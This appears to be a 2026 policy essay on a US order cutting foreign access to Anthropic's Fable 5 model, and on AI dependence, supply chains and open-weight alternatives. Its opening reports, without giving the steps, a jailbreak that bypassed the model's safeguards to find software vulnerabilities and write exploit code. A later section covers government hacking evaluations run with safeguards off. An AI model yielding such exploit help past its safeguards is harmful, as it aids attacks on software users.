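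The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak, and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they imposed controls only after the company refused.

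Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said the technique was essentially asking Fable to read code and fix its faults. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

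Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government and Anthropic's rivals could repeat these tests. Officials did not have two weeks of test results when they acted, though. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for stopping access first and arguing about the technical merits later. That is a reasonable way to handle a possible cyber weapon, but it doesn't explain why the government also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped repair the flaw.

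Some commentators suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models.

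The evidence that the order was meant to punish Anthropic is suggestive but weak. On 26 June another AI developer said it was limiting the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. So officials were worried about more than one company's models. The earlier quarrel may still help explain why Anthropic got an order while its competitor got a request.

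If Sacks's account is right, the order coerced Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it considered the behaviour harmless and the filter also stops more legitimate coding requests. It promised the government expanded early access to important new models, significant computing power for testing, and staff to work on shared priorities. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation, so the order does not explain all of them.

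Still, the pattern resembles Microsoft's reported warning to the International Criminal Court, since refusing would have hurt Anthropic far more than complying. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily.

### What users lost

There is little evidence of serious losses abroad. Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and most people could return to what they had used the week before. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* describes users who already loved the model and dearly missed it, but this does not show that they depended on it.

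Some businesses may have had more trouble. Greenberg Traurig warned that services could fail if a company's software automatically adopted the newest model, and told companies to find every such connection and disable or reroute it. Changing models could also require checks on contracts, data handling and industry rules, so a bank might need much longer to approve a replacement than a programmer, who might switch in a minute.

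The best-documented complaint came from Legion, which has employees in Canada. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* reported that Legion told the court each day of the order disrupted its product and operations. Legion had reason to stress the damage, and its claim doesn't show how foreign businesses coped.

Competition soon weakened the threat further. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that by mid-July, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had led Anthropic to abandon a plan to remove Fable from its subscriptions. In the earlier inequality, L was small because customers had good substitutes. Washington could make L much larger by sending the same letter to every leading American developer. Foreign users would then have to rely on models from elsewhere or on open-weight models that they could run without the developer.

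### What the allies asked for

When the G7 leaders met at Evian three days after the order, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that Europeans would not buy models that Washington could switch off overnight. DW reported that Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption.

That refusal is good evidence that the order was not an attempt to coerce allies. A government seeking concessions would have had an ideal opportunity to demand them when Britain asked. The European Union did join Pax Silica, Washington's alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals, while Fable was still offline. But the EU had been preparing to join before the order, according to Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7*, so its decision can't be counted as a result of the cutoff.

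Several countries suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It would give approved allies or companies access to the most advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences. When Commerce eased the Mythos controls by letter on 26 June, it used the same phrase for a list of American organisations. These organisations and their foreign employees could use the model, but the letter did not create a general way for allied countries to get access.

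Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration with guarantees of future access as his main request, and came home without any. Reiners still thinks the fear of coercion is overblown, because Washington can pressure its allies in ways that would do less damage to the most profitable US companies.

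He is probably right about June, when Washington could not cut off Europe without also cutting off Americans. A trusted-partner scheme would weaken that restraint. If each ally had its own approved channel, Washington could close one and leave the rest open, at much less cost to American companies. It could also tell the excluded country exactly how to regain access. Allies would get better access in ordinary times, but they would be easier to threaten unless the scheme also limited the reasons for removing them.

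Macron's threat to stop buying American models creates pressure against cutting off access. American AI companies want foreign customers, and Macron warned that doing so could reduce the companies' value. One country can do little by leaving alone, particularly if its own firms then fall behind. The EU and Canada have been looking at ways to bargain together, which would make a boycott more costly to American companies.

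### Washington's denial

On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable with talking points against the idea that American technology has a "kill switch". He argued that neither "pausing narrow uses" nor testing a powerful model for 30 days before release amounts to one. He also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures and to describe building rival AI systems from scratch as a waste, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

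The description doesn't fit what had happened a month earlier. After Fable's release, Commerce had barred foreigners from using it for any purpose, however harmless. The cable was right that there is no single button, since the government needed a letter and a company willing to obey it. But users still lost the model the same evening, so the distinction made little practical difference to them.

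The cable offered allies no assurance, because it did not say when Washington would cut off access or what it would do to keep services running. If diplomats persuaded other countries not to develop alternatives, those countries would remain dependent and Washington would keep its leverage. European politicians instead saw a reason to reduce their dependence. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government might switch off overnight.

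### Europe's proposed law

The European Commission had proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June, nine days before the order. The act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require full control of the supply chain without interference from outside Europe. Public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, which in some cases would mean replacing an American service with a European one.

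The act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the national governments must both agree on it, and the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Several European organisations support it, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. In November, members of the Parliament said the act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026).

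The act could reduce Washington's leverage over European governments by keeping their most important systems running. A minister whose tax office and hospitals still work can more easily refuse a demand. The act would do less for private businesses and households, because its rules on assurance levels concern what public bodies buy. If Washington withdrew a popular model, people could still lose a service they used every day.

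Chavez also points out that a European-owned service may run on American chips, software and AI models, which Washington can restrict too. Chips already installed in a European data centre would keep working after an export ban, whereas a model hosted by an American company could disappear within hours. European ownership could therefore delay the loss of a service even where the service still depends on American suppliers.

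Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the act would probably preserve the status quo. In their view, the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but addresses it with rules designed for information security. Europe could remain nearly as exposed as before, despite a great deal of regulation.

### Promises from the cloud companies

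American cloud companies have offered their own protections. Amazon has set up a European cloud operated by EU residents and governed separately from its other regions. Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. It has also promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it had to stop service. Google sells a version of its cloud that customers can run without connecting to outside networks.

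These measures could not stop a cutoff, but Chavez thinks they would make one slower and harder to hide. Even a delay of a few months could help if customers used it to find substitutes. However, a copy of Microsoft's code would not replace a model that only Anthropic can supply.

A company's promise to go to court is also less useful in an emergency. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but complied immediately. Negotiating with the government was its best way to resume business, and Anthropic regained access for its customers faster than most lawsuits could have.

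### Rules for the sender

Chavez proposes that Washington limit its own power instead. It would cut off an ally or trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or stealing a model's weights. It would normally give notice, cite its legal authority and let the partner fix the problem first. A full cutoff would come only after milder steps, and essential public services would keep running even then. Washington could act faster under an emergency procedure.

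The June order would probably have failed these tests even if the jailbreak had counted as an emergency. Chavez would require the government to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with its concern. Commerce could, for example, have blocked certain cybersecurity tasks while still letting foreigners use Fable for translation or accounting.

Such rules would make it harder for Washington to demand a trade concession or a vote at the United Nations in return for AI access. But they could strengthen its threat against a partner that really was evading sanctions. That partner would know what it had to stop doing and would have more reason to believe that stopping would restore the service. In the earlier inequality, p would rise and F would fall.

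The rules would work only if partners believed they would last. Chavez suggests trying them first in export deals that the government supports, then having Congress write them into law. He cites the administration's "ironclad" promise that the United Arab Emirates will keep receiving American chips if it meets security conditions. Breaking such a public promise would damage Washington's reputation, but a later administration could still do it. A law would be harder to undo, although Congress could repeal it or include a broad exception for emergencies.

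Washington accepted a firmer restraint on GPS when it gave up the ability to degrade the civilian signal. There is no obvious equivalent for a model that runs on an American company's servers, because whoever operates the servers can always turn the model off. To give up that power, the company would have to give its partners a copy they could run themselves, and it would then lose much of its control over how they used the model.

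Even the GPS commitment came too late to keep Europe dependent. Europe was already building Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, and continued to build it. Chavez concludes that Washington should make its offer on AI now, while the EU is still writing its rules and its largest investments are only plans.

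## What is lost when AI is taken away

The order of June 2026 was a poor test of how much people depend on AI, because it removed a model that the public had used for only three days. Figures on how many people use AI are also a poor test. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts nearly 7.8 million code changes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helped 185,517 people write over 13 months. The tool labels each change it contributes to, so researchers can count the changes, but they cannot tell from the count how many of those people could have written the same code without the tool, or how much longer they would have taken.

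Only a withdrawal can show what people lose when AI is taken away, and anecdotes about withdrawals are unreliable. During one outage of Claude, a startup founder joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%. NDTV repeated the figure in a headline, *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023, giving researchers an early chance to measure the loss. Access returned late that month after its developer, OpenAI, responded to the concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. Programmers in all three countries had behaved similarly before the ban, so a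 gap that opened just afterwards was probably due to it.

This first draft reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. Only about 2.4% of users published one on a normal day. The ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points, and only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

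Many Italians looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymous network. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the time people spent looking for ways round the block might explain the brief drop in releases.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the draft a year later and no longer found a sharp fall. It used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on either side of the ban. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working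 days of the ban. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with faulty code, because they could not easily spot the faults.

*Beyond Code* (2025), which covers a longer period, found almost the reverse. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced users saw no significant change.

The ChatGPT ban is weak evidence of dependence because analyses disagree about whether beginners did better or worse during it. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, and anyone with a VPN could still reach ChatGPT. The ban is now mostly of historical interest, though it shows how quickly people look for substitutes.

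### What stops during an outage

AI services fail often enough that researchers can study many short withdrawals. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, recorded 5,868 failures at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Some traders there run programs that profit from price gaps between exchanges. The blockchain records when traders release new programs and when existing ones trade, so Wu could tell whether an outage stopped people from writing software or stopped the software itself.

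When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level that day. It was 82% the next day, 66% the day after and 123% on the third day, though neither the 82% nor the 123% was statistically distinguishable from normal. Wu attributes this pattern to outages delaying programs in final testing immediately and those at an earlier stage a day or two later. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so the rebound made up for only part of the loss. That total is uncertain, because one of Wu's two margins of error includes zero.

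The statistical model assumes that each extra hour of disruption cuts releases by the same proportion. If releases fall to 0.67 of their normal level after eight hours, the cut is about 5% for each hour. Applying that rate to a cutoff lasting weeks would be unwise, because traders who expect the service back by evening may wait, while those who expect it to stay off have a reason to find another model or write the code themselves.

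The AI outage is the most likely cause of the drop. Wu counted all the lasting programs that the same traders released, most of which had nothing to do with trading. On the day of the outage, the number of traders releasing one was still 94% of normal. Allowing for simultaneous failures at cloud companies did not change the result. But the blockchain doesn't record who uses which AI service, so Wu had to infer the traders' dependence on AI from the timing.

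Programs that were already running carried on. Trades that exploit price gaps ran at 99% of their usual rate during outages. The programs that make these trades act within milliseconds, so they cannot wait the several seconds a language model takes to answer. Forced sales of the collateral behind loans did fall well below their usual level. Wu could not fully explain this, but the shortfall did not clearly begin and end with the outages.

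A cutoff would leave much AI-written software working but make it harder to change. The damage would grow as faults appeared and other systems changed. A service that sends every customer's question to an AI model would stop at once, unless it had another model or human staff to take over.

Investors in ordinary shares also seem to use AI. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during them, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. It isn't clear that this harmed investors, since most could place the same order an hour later.

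### Working without AI

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came across dependence on AI while measuring how it affected programmers' speed. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. It began a larger one that August, but more and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated how much AI now helped. Dubach reports from METR's figures that 57 programmers took part, and that 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI.

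People can be very reluctant to lose a tool even if it saves them little time. This would matter in a real cutoff, because a target decides whether to give in based on the loss it expects, and that may be larger than the loss researchers would measure.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, were asked to go without language models for four working days. They kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards. Participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and found ordinary web searches laborious, and one worked overtime. Some asked other people for help and found it better than the AI's, and several felt prouder of work they had done alone. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would not have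 joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

The researchers chose participants who relied heavily on AI, so the results can't be generalized to most workers. The participants also knew they would get AI back in four days, which made it easy to postpone work. But few other studies show as clearly what people do in the first days after losing AI. Most of the participants kept working, but more slowly.

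In customer service, AI can leave people better at their jobs after it is gone. According to research that Wu cites, support staff who had used an assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. It is less certain that this lasts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that an assistant helped staff respond faster and improved ratings most for those who had started with the lowest. It left for later research whether staff gain or lose skills in the long run.

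### Whether people lose their skills

If people forget how to do the work themselves, they lose the most obvious substitute for AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres and published their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025.

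*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI, or six fewer patients in every hundred. The doctors were experienced. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

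However, the study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Overworked doctors may miss more growths. Patients examined without AI may also have been less likely to have growths.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. Seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%,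 39.5% and 36.3%. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after losing AI as before they had it.

The Norwegian trial is the better guide to a cutoff because its doctors lost the software completely. It could have missed a small decline in detection, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, though, the margin of error runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A fall as large as the 31% estimated in the Polish study therefore looks unlikely among them, although that figure is for the odds of finding an adenoma, a slightly different measure.

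Experiments on simpler tasks have found that people can do worse without AI after only minutes of using it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, while the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

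That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, where weak participants who had the AI could pass by copying its answers. The second trial corrected this by testing people beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% for those who had lost the AI against 77% for those who had never had it. In the same trial, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worse than those who said they had asked for hints, but participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI also did worse than those who had never had it.

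Ten or fifteen minutes with AI is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while many of the others had copied answers. Participants earned the same whether or not they got the problems right, so some may have stopped trying once they lost the AI. A hospital or power company could expect its staff to try harder. The experiments are more worrying for students, who may never learn a skill at all.

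### Three depths of dependence

The losses in these studies differ in kind as well as size. AI is a convenience if people can still do the work without it, but more slowly or less well. It is embedded if a process stops until someone rebuilds it, for example by connecting another model or returning to a manual procedure. It is essential if nobody can rebuild the process in a reasonable time, because the staff have left, people have lost the skills or the older system no longer exists.

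The table compares three imaginary firms, each of which normally produces 100 a week. The numbers are invented.

| Depth | What happens without AI | Loss over a year | Loss still to come after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Everyone works 10% more slowly | 520 | 480 |
| Embedded | Production stops for three weeks, then returns to normal | 300 | 0 |
| Essential | 60% of production stops for the whole year | 3,120 | 2,880 |

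The firm with embedded AI suffers most in the first week, but after a month it has nothing left to gain by meeting the demand. The firm that slows down loses more over the year, though it may never face a crisis. Only the third firm has a large and lasting reason to meet the demand.

Short outages can show that people rely on AI, but not whether they could manage without it. The Ethereum traders may have been unable to finish their programs by hand, or they may have found it easier to wait. A test lasting several weeks would show which was true.

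### How deep dependence had gone by late 2026

The table gives a cautious reading of the evidence.

| Use | Effect of losing AI | Likely depth |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new trading software | A third fewer traders released programs on the day (Wu) | At least a convenience, possibly embedded |
| Running existing trading software | No detectable change in most trades (Wu) | Little or no dependence |
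| Buying and selling shares | About 6% less trading (Cheng and colleagues; He) | Convenience in 2023 |
| Study and office work | Delays, lower standards and avoided tasks (Oh and colleagues) | Mostly convenience, deeper for some coding |
| Finding growths in colonoscopy | No significant loss in Norway, a possible loss in Poland | Convenience |

Software maintenance is the most likely of these uses of AI to become essential. Many engineers say they have stopped writing code and now direct AI to do it, according to Fortune (2026). Experienced engineers who stopped recently could presumably start again, though slowly at first. The risk is greater at a company that has replaced them with people who have only ever worked with AI, and that has accumulated code no employee has read. Such a company could keep its programs running after a cutoff but might be unable to repair a serious fault.

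These studies covered only one hospital procedure, and none tested how a government department, a bank's payment system or a power grid would cope without AI. Counting the civil servants or nurses who have AI accounts would not show this either, because the same product can be a convenience in one office and essential in another. If a hospital uses AI to draft letters, doctors can write them instead. If AI sorts scans by urgency, the queue may stall until staff set up another way to sort it. If the hospital has dismissed most of its radiologists because AI reads the scans, it can't replace them in a month.

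An organisation can test how much it depends on AI by switching it off for a few days and recording what stops, how long staff take to restore it, and what they cannot restore at all. Repeating the test would also keep older methods in use. A grid operator that forecasts demand with AI, for instance, could keep its previous forecasting program and have staff run it once a month. This costs money every year and looks wasteful until the AI service is withdrawn, so firms under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to stop, which would deepen their dependence even if they used AI no more than before.

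## Who could withhold AI, and what could replace it

An AI service needs chips, a data centre, a model and usually an application built on the model. Different companies and governments control these layers. Losing an account affects a user immediately, but a country that can no longer buy new chips may not feel the effects for months.

Akimitsu compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table gives the position as of July 2026.

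| Layer | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | About 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of leading models | Largest firm, 19% | About 1,150 |

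Models are the least concentrated layer in the table. However, the table's figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, so its customers can switch unusually easily. The figure probably makes the market look more open than it is for a bank or a hospital. Models are still highly concentrated by country, with American and Chinese organisations releasing 147 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025.

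### Chips and data centres

Nvidia, an American company, supplies about 86% of AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced processors. A government with authority over Nvidia or these factories could interrupt the supply of new chips. But the chips a country already owns would keep working, so it would not immediately lose any computing capacity.

A ban on new chips would harm a country by making it fall behind. If the country's need for compute doubled every year, it would have half of what it needed after one year and a quarter after two. Better software would offset some of this. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so it would fall to an eighth over two years. That estimate concerns training, and the cost of running models may fall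 at a different rate. Either way, a chip ban gives its target time to prepare, which makes it a poor way to force a decision by a deadline. Its main value to the sender may be that it leaves the target with little compute of its own to fall back on if someone later closes its AI accounts.

The United States and China have about 90% of the compute for frontier AI, according to the most widely quoted figure on data centres. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, says this compute is located in the two countries, citing data from June 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The figure is old for such a fast-growing industry. Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But American projects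 move faster than most, so the American share has probably not fallen sharply.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the two countries control this compute, which is different from saying that it is located there. The American owner of a data centre in Ireland must obey American orders, but the Irish government could send police into the building. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

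A cloud company can immediately stop everything a customer runs or stores there by closing the account. The customer can move to another cloud company if one has room. Building a replacement takes much longer. In the United States, a new power station typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years. Smaller projects are quicker. Britain increased its public AI capacity about tenfold in a year, mostly with Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. But a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which draws roughly 5 megawatts.

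CNAS warns that building national data centres only shifts a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another, since Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects CNAS tracks. That is true, but having the data centres still gives the country more time to respond to a cutoff.

### Models and applications

A developer can withdraw a model within minutes by making its servers reject requests. Buying the model through a separate cloud company offers no protection. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers on the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else because the government's order applied to the model's supplier.

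Applications come from many more companies, and if one of them cuts off a customer, usually only a single task stops. The customer can often buy a rival product, though recovering data from the old one may be harder, as Nayara found when Microsoft cut it off. But many applications depend on the same few models, so software for doctors and software for lawyers could fail together if both use the same developer's model.

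Some application companies have already reduced this risk. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, in which nearly half the companies that responded ran most of their work on open-weight models. Most of these companies used their own hardware or American hosting companies. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut them off, but the US government could still order the hosting companies to do so.

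### How good the open-weight models are

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI, examined its hacking ability in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, taking control of the target, while the best closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

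These results matter for cyber defence but are a poor guide to how well Kimi K3 would replace a closed model for office work. The institutes tested only cyber skills and called their results preliminary. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from those models.

Broader measures show a smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese open-weight model from June was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average lag since January at about four months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures, and measures the lag by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American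 one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap remains wider in hacking, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months.

Losing three to six months of progress would be a minor setback for most work, because people were doing the same jobs with models of that quality last summer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Cyber defence is an exception, because a defender who loses the newest models may still face attackers who have them.

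### The compute to serve a country

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but running a large one takes expensive equipment. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for each installation of its Kimi K3 model. A government cloud in Abu Dhabi has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, enough for about 60 such installations. CNAS lists the cloud's budget as $3.54 billion.

How much AI a whole country needs depends on how people use it. Suppose that 25 million people each use 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, for a total of 2.5 trillion. If a million programmers also run AI agents that use 10 million tokens each per day, the total rises to 12.5 trillion. These usage figures are invented, but the total is less than a third of the 40 trillion tokens a day that Cloutier and colleagues report for Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models. One large hosting company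 could therefore serve a medium-sized country, although different models need different amounts of compute per token. Fireworks is American, however, so a country in dispute with the US government might not be able to rely on it.

According to Epoch AI, there is also a lot of compute that the leading AI developers don't use. Its owners could use some of it to run open-weight models in an emergency. But Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

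### Relying on Chinese releases

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing has been considering how much access to allow overseas. In July 2026, officials discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In a speech that month, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for security and control, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

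On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and began requiring companies to register before exporting them. A spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, how the draft would treat different kinds of access:

| Kind of access | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
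| New open-source releases | Automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Controlled, with easier terms on the company's own overseas cloud |
| Using a restricted model over the internet | Outside the controls |

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), so the draft is mild in practice. But it would let officials refuse the next release, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply. The draft would also leave foreigners free to use Chinese models over the internet, which is the easiest kind of access to withdraw.

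The US government might also interfere. In July it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and many American technology companies objected. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, says that the government debated a ban and decided against it.

Neither government can recall a model that someone has already downloaded. A country that stores several models on its own machines would keep them whatever happened later, although they would gradually become outdated. Because Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, a country worried about Beijing can store an American model that is only about three months behind the best Chinese one.

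### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no country can build its own frontier models, and that it doesn't need to. They recommend combining several cheaper protections:

- guarantees of access, negotiated between governments
- domestic data centres for sensitive public services
- open-weight models as a fallback
- computing capacity shared with neighbouring countries
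- training for people who can test and run AI systems
- ordinary cyber security, such as fixing known flaws quickly.

They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model on local machines. Critical services should regularly practise switching to the local model. They estimate that domestic data centres for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost a few million.

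This is good advice for keeping a government running, and a government whose own systems still work can hold out longer. But the low-cost version would not protect everyone else. The Abu Dhabi cloud alone cost roughly ten times as much as the data centres in Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, though the costs are rough order-of-magnitude figures. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that small and medium-sized businesses would be hit hardest by a disruption. They also say that in cyber defence an older model would provide a minimum level of protection but not parity. The strategy depends partly on promises from Washington or Beijing, and either government could break them.

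### Two weeks or fifty

The speed of replacement matters even more if economies come to depend on AI much more than they do now. Suppose an economy produces 100 a week, 60% of its output relies on AI, and it cannot at first replace 90% of that portion. A cutoff reduces output by 54 in the first week. If rival models are available and have capacity for new customers, the share it cannot replace might halve every two weeks. If the country must first build data centres, that share might halve only every 50 weeks. As in the earlier example, the table covers one year and assumes that yielding has a 50% chance of ending the cutoff and that the target does not fear further demands.

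| Weeks since the cutoff began | Loss still to come, rivals on sale | Largest demand worth meeting | Loss still to come, compute must be built | Largest demand worth meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 184 | 92 | 2,015 | 1,007 |
| 4 | 46 | 23 | 1,803 | 902 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 1,414 | 707 |

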